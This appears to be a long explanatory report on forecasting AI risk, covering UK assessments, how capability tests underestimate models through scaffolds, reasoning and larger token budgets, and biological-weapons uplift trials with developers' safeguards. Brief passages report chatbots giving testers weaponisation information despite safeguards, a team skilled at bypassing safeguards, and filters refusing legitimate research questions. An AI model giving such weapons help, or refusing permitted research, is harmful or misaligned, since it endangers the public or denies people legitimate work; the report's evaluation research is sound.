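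The same document put the chance of unanticipated risks at 95% or more, much higher than the chance it gave that hacking would stay partly manual. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the same scale in *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, which said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. In a later assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". The earlier forecast had used the same word for 2025.

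### The House of Lords discounts catastrophe

A committee of Britain's upper house spent the second half of 2023 asking what language models would mean for the country over the next three years. Its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), appeared on 2 February 2024, after evidence from 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written submissions. The committee borrowed its definitions of harm from the government's National Risk Register:

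| Level | Economic cost in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Minor | Millions | 1–8 | 1–17 |

These are high thresholds. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 affected 30% of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million, so it counts as "limited" by cost. An attack a hundred times as expensive would still fall short of "catastrophic". Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales in the 18 years to March 2021, less than a tenth of the deaths needed for "catastrophic".

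The committee expected language models mainly to make existing crimes easier and cheaper over the next three years, with minor to moderate effects. It concluded that catastrophic harm was "not likely" in that time but that nobody could rule it out, and it gave no probability. Elsewhere the report uses phrases from the government's probability scale, such as "remote chance", but "not likely" isn't on that scale. If it meant "unlikely", which is, the chance of catastrophe within three years would be at least one in four, which the committee surely did not intend. The definition of catastrophic harm also leaves unclear whether an attack that costs tens of billions of pounds but kills nobody would count.

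Much of the evidence was about current use. In September 2023, Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his company saw little or no direct sign of AI in the attacks it dealt with (*Large language models*, 2023). The company's research suggested that models made attackers slightly more efficient and capable. This was good evidence of how criminals were using AI in 2023, but weak evidence of what more determined attackers could do with models, or of what models still in training could do.

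The government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that officials understood the warning signs for pandemics well, but "we do not have that spelled out" for catastrophic AI risks. The committee called this gap an "intelligence blind spot". The new institute's job included describing what might go wrong and how to measure it.

This is hard to reconcile with a three-year judgement, because if nobody knows what the warning signs would look like, their absence is no reason for confidence. The committee did have other grounds. A biological attack would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities, and a better chatbot doesn't supply the materials or the facilities. That reasoning is fairly strong for biology but much weaker for hacking, where an attacker needs little more than computers and access to a model.

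The committee also noted that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or minimising risk. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had submitted evidence. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from rules against open-weight rivals, while one that publishes them has reason to describe the danger as remote. These interests make it harder to judge the risk by counting expert opinions, though they don't show which estimates were wrong.

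When the committee asked ministers about defences against near-term risks, the government listed existing work on cybersecurity, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation, but declined to say whether it was expanding any of these efforts. On catastrophic risk, the minister for AI cited the institute's "foundational" research.

The committee thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and advised it to spend less effort on extreme risks and more on immediate harms and commercial opportunities. But it also wanted the institute to publish warning indicators for catastrophic risk as an immediate priority, and it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models because it thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies was naïve. These positions are compatible, because a government can reasonably give an unlikely disaster lower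 priority if it also funds a way to find out whether the disaster has become likely. Without the indicators and tests, it would have only the three-year estimate to judge by.

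## How much capability tests miss: measurements from 2023 to 2026

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) estimated how much a model could improve after the most expensive part of its training. It sorted the improvements into five kinds: teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better, building a scaffold around it, choosing among several of its answers, and training it further on better data.

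These improvements are hard to compare, because five extra points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than five on a history test. Davidson and colleagues therefore expressed them all as equivalent increases in training compute. An enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of *k* if the plain model would need *k* times as much training compute to match the enhanced one. For example, if a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 60% with a new tool, and a model without the tool needs 5 × 10^24 training operations to reach 60%, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

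Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these tests, tool use improved Toolformer's results by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives one example of each kind of improvement.

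| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffold | LATS, an agent that can learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
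| Choosing answers | A second model rates 100 solutions and picks one | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned science texts | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, while the further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Some enhancements cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Many organisations could therefore afford to improve a model like GPT-4 if they had its weights, although very few could train one.

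Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' published scores and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a minimum, and had little confidence in any single figure. The enhancements also help with fewer tasks than the equivalent increase in training would. A calculator helps a model with sums, for example, while 20 times more training helps it with nearly everything. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with extra training on human instructions and preferences, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Multiplying the gains together could overstate their combined effect, because two enhancements may correct the same mistakes.

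In March 2024, METR's example procedure for testing dangerous capabilities included a safety margin for later enhancements (METR, 2024). The developer might make these before the next round of tests, or reckless outsiders might, particularly if someone stole the weights.

### Turning a gain into time

A compute-equivalent gain also gives a rough idea of how much sooner an enhancement makes a capability available. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a gain of *k* corresponds to ln *k* / ln *g* years of growth. At 4.5 times a year, a gain of 5 corresponds to about 1.1 years and a gain of 20 to about 2.0 years.

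Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). For AI models in general, it estimates slightly slower growth, by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010.

| Gain | 4× a year | 4.5× a year | 5× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
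| 10 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 2.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Improvements in training methods matter more than the exact growth rate, which makes little difference. If the methods become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei told the Senate, using 5 times more compute each year has the effect of using 10 times more, and a 20-fold gain equals only 1.3 years of progress. So an enhancement of the kind Davidson and colleagues surveyed might bring a capability forward by about eight months to two years on the tasks it helps with, which is a large shift compared with a warning of "two to three years".

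### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Users of GPT-3 had already found that asking it to reason step by step improved its answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train the new models to reason at length before replying.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the gain from reasoning training in terms of training compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other tests and models, including Anthropic's, ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred around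 10. By the table above, a tenfold increase is about a year and a half of growth in training compute, yet reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

About half of the gain seemed to come from reasoning training and half from letting the model think for longer. This split is shaky because Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training. The split still matters for misuse, because a developer pays for the training once, while whoever uses the model pays for longer thinking with every answer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

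Reasoning didn't improve scores on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. It hardly helped models guess where a photograph was taken or write fiction. Reasoning training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the share of real work that gained nothing is probably larger than a tenth. A hacker can quickly see whether a program gets into a system, while a biologist may wait weeks to learn whether a procedure worked. One would therefore expect reasoning training to have helped hackers sooner than biologists.

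The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended the slower trend in mid-2024 would have expected less than half the progress that followed.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* described the compute used for reasoning training as growing tenfold every few months. At that pace, it would match the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year, and its growth would then have to slow. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute overall than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The "under 1%" figure from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what the leading companies now spend after pre-training, though it may still be a fair guide to what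 an outsider would spend to add a tool or a prompt to a finished model.

### Had reinforcement learning used up the gap?

The dispute among readers of Gabriel's post on overhang in 2025 was partly about how much capability tests miss. Those who thought reinforcement learning had already drawn out most of the accessible ability pointed to coding. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a software benchmark with only a command line, against 74% in a more elaborate set-up. METR had worked hard on its own scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for the developers' next round of post-training. One reader proposed limiting the uncertainty by measuring a model on the kinds of task it has practised and assuming that, with better elicitation, it could do equally well on messier ones.

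The other side's best evidence came from tasks that AI companies had given less attention. Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, which it did poorly, and the company blamed many of its mistakes on inadequate prompts and tools. One reader saw such errors much less often in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding product, which the company had put far more effort into. Another replied that models are worse at operating ordinary computer programs than at writing code, so better scaffolding might not help much. A more speculative worry was that existing ways of eliciting ability will work less well as models advance, so the gap could widen unnoticed.

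One of the sceptics conceded that the rise of reasoning models had revealed an overhang in post-training. This weakens the sceptics' case quite a lot. In early 2024 METR could already see that its scaffolds were adding only a limited amount to GPT-4, and within months a different method produced a gain of around 10. Low returns from familiar methods are good evidence that those methods are nearing their limits, but little evidence about how much an untried method would add.

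### Eliciting an ability or creating one

It's also possible that GPT-4o did not have o1's abilities, and that OpenAI added them in later training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, May 2026) defines this distinction using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with limited attempts and computing power. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within that set more reliable, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

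Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original gives an answer *y* with probability p₀(y), the answer earns reward R(y), and β is the strength of the penalty, the best the training can do is:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer whose original probability was zero stays at zero.

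Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Training raises the success rate to 13% with β at 0.2, and to 96% with β at 0.1. On a test that allows one attempt per question, this would look like a new ability, although the original model could already solve the problem occasionally. A tester who sampled five answers from the original model would have had a 0.5% chance of seeing a correct one. Someone who sampled 5,000 would almost certainly have got one, and could have used it if they could recognise it.

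Li and Liu describe a range of cases. At one end, the model already does something reliably, such as following a format, and training only makes it more consistent. They still class rare successes like the one above as elicitation. They use "discovery" for tasks that need such a long chain of unlikely steps that repeated sampling almost never completes it, and training has to be combined with search, tools or rewards for partial progress. At the far end, the model lacks the necessary information and can't get it from its own output.

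Calling a gain latent is therefore a claim about the older model, and it affects when we say the danger began. If the ability was latent, people were exposed to it from the day the older model came out, and the tests at that time were wrong. If later training created the ability, those tests may have been right, and the danger began with the new training. A higher score doesn't show which explanation is correct. The most direct check is to give the older model many more attempts and see whether it ever succeeds. But the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed, so an ability may be latent for a government with a large computing budget and out of reach for a lone criminal.

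Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that original models matched or beat their retrained versions when each had enough attempts, which suggests that the training elicits abilities the models already had. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that it combines old skills into new ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could control everything a model had learned and check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles without any wrong moves.

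On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models were already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the models had almost never made, though it reinforced some wrong moves too. Training steadily raised the share of puzzles that the models solved on the first attempt, but it hardly raised the share that the larger models solved within 16 attempts.

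A "nearly absent" move may still be within reach of somebody with enough attempts, so the question remains open. The models were also very small and played a board game. Forecasters may find it more useful that a model's performance after reinforcement learning could be predicted from how well it had learned to predict human games beforehand. A similar pattern held for a language model trained on mathematical text. If it also holds for much larger models, developers could estimate some of the benefit of post-training before they do it.

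### The AI Security Institute's test of larger budgets

Giving a finished model more attempts and more tokens is also the simplest way to look for hidden ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most systematic study of this kind so far. The researchers gave six models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. Three were successive generations from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three were from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

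All six models used the same simple scaffold. When a model's working text passed 130,000 tokens, it wrote a summary to replace the older parts and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers to each task, but the run ended if another model judged that it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. In one condition, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other, it showed whether the answer was right or, on the medical test, how many points it had earned. Each model had five runs per task in each condition.

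McFadyen and colleagues then drew success curves. Each curve shows the share of runs that had found a correct answer within a given number of tokens, or the average best score so far where a test gives partial credit. If the curve is flat at the right-hand edge, more tokens used in the same way probably won't help. If it is still rising, the test ended while results were still improving.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Study's cap, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
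|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

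The last column is calculated from the others and somewhat changes how the results compare. Scores on the two software tests barely rose, but the usual budgets were already large and the study less than doubled them. Relative to the increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rose nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The medical result is stronger evidence of a ceiling, since a budget 625 times larger made practically no difference. That ceiling may be due to the scaffold or the marking method rather than the models' medical ability.

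The 12-point gains should also be read with some caution. They differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. McFadyen and colleagues also scored each run by its best answer, even if the model later abandoned it. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests.

For hacking, they reused data from up to ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or computer and retrieve hidden text. Each run was capped at 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap. Three of the five models that attempted the institute's 32-step simulated network attack were also still improving at the cap. The institute's results are therefore only a lower bound on what these models could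 do.

Feedback made a big difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when it was told whether its answer was right, and 9 points when it was not told. The feedback itself had no clear benefit on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can get this kind of feedback from it, so a tester who withholds feedback may underestimate what the attacker can do. A real novice trying to grow a pathogen wouldn't have such feedback, so a tester who provides it on a question about that task gives the model unrealistic help.

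Dividing a budget among ten runs and counting a question as solved if any run succeeded also raised the average score on all five tests in the main experiment. The score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Each run needs enough tokens to make progress before it is worth adding another.

### Why a fixed budget is harder on newer models

Testing every model with the same number of tokens can understate progress, because newer models can make headway on harder problems, which take longer. In an invented example, an old model scores 30% with a million tokens and 31% with ten million, while a new one scores 40% and 60%. The measured improvement is 10 points with the smaller budget and 29 with the larger one.

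On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest models in the main experiment, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured how many tasks each model could solve in at least two runs, how consistently it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on every test and were more consistent on all but the medical one. These improvements were greatest on the harder tasks in the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

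Some effects, however, make test limits less of a handicap for newer models. On four of the six tests in this analysis, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a small budget held them back less. They also tended to benefit less from separate runs, and on some tests from repeated submissions, because they were more often right the first time. Limiting a new model to one attempt may therefore matter less than it used to, although limiting its tokens matters more.

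If extra tokens couldn't bring the oldest models up to the level of their successors on FrontierMath, then much of the later progress was probably not hidden capability that more thorough testing of the older models would have revealed. The sceptics in the 2025 dispute were right about that, at least for this method and this test. But testing at the usual token budget missed more capability in the newer models than in the older ones, so the elicitation gap did not simply shrink as post-training improved.

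### The scaffold matters as well

The institute used one scaffold throughout, whereas *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another made it write a plan and then carry it out. The most elaborate divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress and could ask for changes.

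On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simplest scaffold and 84% with the most elaborate, a 28-point difference. GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points. Before collecting any data, Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The prediction held for Anthropic's three models on the easier level but failed on the harder one, where Opus, the strongest of them, varied the most. More structure did not always help. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored only 23% on the easier level when it had to plan first.

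The 28-point difference is uncertain. It excludes runs that failed because of a software fault on Anthropic's side, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the difference may be due to tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work. Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which may have given a planning scaffold more room to improve the results. Still, Starace cites a similar difference from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

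The difference between two models' published scores may come from their scaffolds, and readers usually have no way to tell. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models on medicine, law, education and other subjects. Only 21% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off, and only 18% gave the date of the test. The typical paper used models about 10 points behind the best then available on Epoch AI's index, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace, and this lag was growing by 4 points a year. But most of the dates behind that figure are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the lag was only 3.5 points, or about three months. Papers that report their dates may be more careful than others, so the true lag could well be between the two figures.

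About half of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" rather than the particular model tested, so a legislator who reads that AI cannot do something may be reading about a cheaper model from last year with its reasoning switched off.

### What a test at release can bound

A successful run proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a failure proves much less. If a model fails five independent runs at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to conclude that the rate is below 1%. With enough runs, they can reasonably put a limit on what somebody could do with the same model, tools, budget and feedback. This limit is useful because many would-be criminals will have less skill and money than the testers.

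The limit loosens as prices fall, even if the model never changes. At the fortyfold yearly fall in price that OpenAI estimated, an attacker who can afford 50 million tokens today could afford two billion in a year. If the success rate is still rising by 5 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, the larger budget would add 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, especially where safety decisions depend on them. Testers could extend such a curve to estimate what a larger budget would add, but its slope may change.

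Testers can also train a model on examples of a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, to see how good it becomes. This is a more demanding test than prompting, and it covers some of what a thief with the weights might do. Redwood Research points out that it can fail if the model needs more examples than the testers have, or if it does better with its own strategies than by imitating people. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", so testers have to check it for each kind of task and each new generation of models.

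Tests at release cannot establish an upper limit on what people will later do with a model using new data, training methods or tools. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting below the level of capability believed to be dangerous. Their survey suggests a buffer of at least one or two years of growth in training compute, but it does not show how large the buffer should be for any particular danger. Some combinations of cleaner data and majority voting improved maths test results as much as increasing training compute more than 2,000-fold would, and nobody has measured comparable figures for biological weapons.

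The right size for the buffer also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, test again when someone finds a better scaffold, and withdraw the model, so its buffer only has to cover improvements made before the next test. If a developer publishes the weights, the buffer has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people keep copies.

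## Biological weapons: from the 2023 warning to precautionary safeguards

When Dario Amodei warned the US Senate in July 2023 that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks, nobody had published a controlled comparison between planners with a chatbot and planners with only the internet. The first two such studies appeared in January 2024, and neither showed a clear advantage for the planners with a chatbot.

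The first came from the RAND Corporation, an American think-tank. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan an attack in one of four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans would have been a workable basis for an attack.

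Scores across all 15 teams, including three extra teams with different mixes of skills, ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. With that much variation, a trial of 12 teams could have detected only a very large effect. The best score went to a team experienced in bypassing chatbots' safeguards, but its result came mostly from careful reading of scientific papers. One of the chatbots also refused to answer many questions, so the trial partly measured its safeguards rather than its knowledge.

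OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions without refusing. Participants had up to five hours to write answers to tasks covering each stage of creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

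Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics disputed that last point. They objected that OpenAI had applied a correction that made significance harder to reach, and that the result would have been significant without it. Walsh also noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, which hid partial progress. Both trials tested planning and finding information, not whether anyone could make anything. They were reasonable evidence that 2023 chatbots did not transform attack planning, but were much too small to show that the effect was zero.

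### Models overtake the experts on paper

By early 2025 models were outscoring specialists on harder questions, about why an experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had developed a set of 322 such questions, the Virology Capabilities Test. Answering them takes knowledge that usually comes from experience and that textbooks often leave out. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. It outscored 94% of the virologists.

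This removed a convenient way of showing that a model was safe. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a later laboratory trial explains that companies had been able to point to models doing worse than experts on biology tests. If a model can't match an expert on paper, it probably can't replace one in a laboratory. Once it does match the expert, the test no longer rules out that it could replace one, but doesn't show that it could, because a novice might be unable to use the answers.

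Developers therefore also ran their own uplift trials, in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. After its small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran another with Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the notable uplift in these trials contributed to the company's decision to strengthen Opus 4's safeguards. Uplift studies of this period often had only eight to ten participants, which can suggest an effect but is too few to put a useful upper limit on its size.

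### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The company's policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model had it. The safeguards included filters aimed at weapons-related questions and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights.

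Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" in biology. OpenAI used this rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though again the company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Google also increased its precautions that year.

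Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that makes novices at least three times as likely to succeed. A trial estimates that a model doubles their chances, with a plausible range from no effect to quadrupling them. Under this standard, the company would add the safeguards because the trial has not ruled out a threefold effect. It would not add them if it waited for proof, since the true effect may well be smaller.

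The choice of rule affects how carefully developers test. If a rule requires safeguards only after danger is proven, a company can avoid them by running small, careless trials that always give inconclusive results. If the rule requires safeguards unless the company can rule out the danger, inconclusive results leave the safeguards in place, so the company has a reason to fund better trials.

METR argues on practical grounds that developers should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

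Filters also refuse legitimate questions. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that some scientists worry tighter limits could slow medical research. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes "trusted access", in which qualified researchers get more capable tools for defensive work. That would help people at established institutions, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and small laboratories may find it harder to prove that they do.

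The safeguards are also imperfect. Experts whom AI companies had hired as testers told the *Times* in April 2026 that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The companies replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm. Settling that disagreement would require comparing the chatbots' answers with what people can find through ordinary web searches.

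Critics can reasonably object that "cannot rule out" makes a threshold impossible to falsify. Once models beat experts on most written tests, no written test can rule out the risk, and each new model will probably do better. If a laboratory trial finds no effect, the company can say that the participants used the model badly or that newer models are more capable. Outsiders can't easily check because companies often rely on internal tests. This problem has led to proposals for shared thresholds, including *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

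The objection is right about what the labels mean. "High" and "ASL-3" describe what a company could not rule out in 2025, and a legislator who cites them as proof that AI can help a novice build a weapon is misreading them. It is a weaker argument against precautions, because people routinely insure against things they can't prove will happen. But a company should say in advance what evidence would allow it to relax the safeguards, or they will become permanent regardless of what further trials show.

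### A trial at the laboratory bench

The best evidence so far on what novices can physically do comes from Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

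Nobody taught the participants any techniques or gave them written procedures. They had to work out for themselves how to do three core tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without.

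Most forecasters had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table compares what happened with some of their median forecasts and with the rates the trial's designers had assumed when choosing its size.

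| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

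The group with AI made more partial progress, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When the task was to keep human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses some confidence that there was no large effect and reports signs of modest help. That seems fair for these tasks and these models.

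The result is also relevant to Amodei's Senate forecast, because the trial began just before his two-to-three-year window opened. The best models of mid-2025, with their filters turned off, did not fill in all the missing steps for novices, even in a well-stocked laboratory.

### Why written tests and the bench disagreed

Zhang and colleagues published a trial in the same month as Active Site's and got a very different result with models of the same generation. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts.

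Despite the large relative gain, novices with AI still got most answers wrong. According to a commentary on the study, *Novice Uplift?*, their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, well below the best model at the time.

Laboratory work adds difficulties that a written test leaves out. One is hands-on skill. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Another is knowing how to use the models. Two-fifths of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment could have helped a model work out what went wrong. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice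 with chatbots might not have helped much.

Active Site's trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because it provided the equipment and materials and divided the project into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain supplies without alerting anyone, set up somewhere to work and join the stages together. But a determined attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks or bring in someone with experience. The trial's results can't be converted into a probability that a real plot would succeed.

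*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that bad advice contributed to the participants' failures, which much of the early discussion had attributed to poor laboratory skill. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose components and a method at a computer before doing any bench work. According to the original count, 56 people with AI requested the right components but only 12 completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

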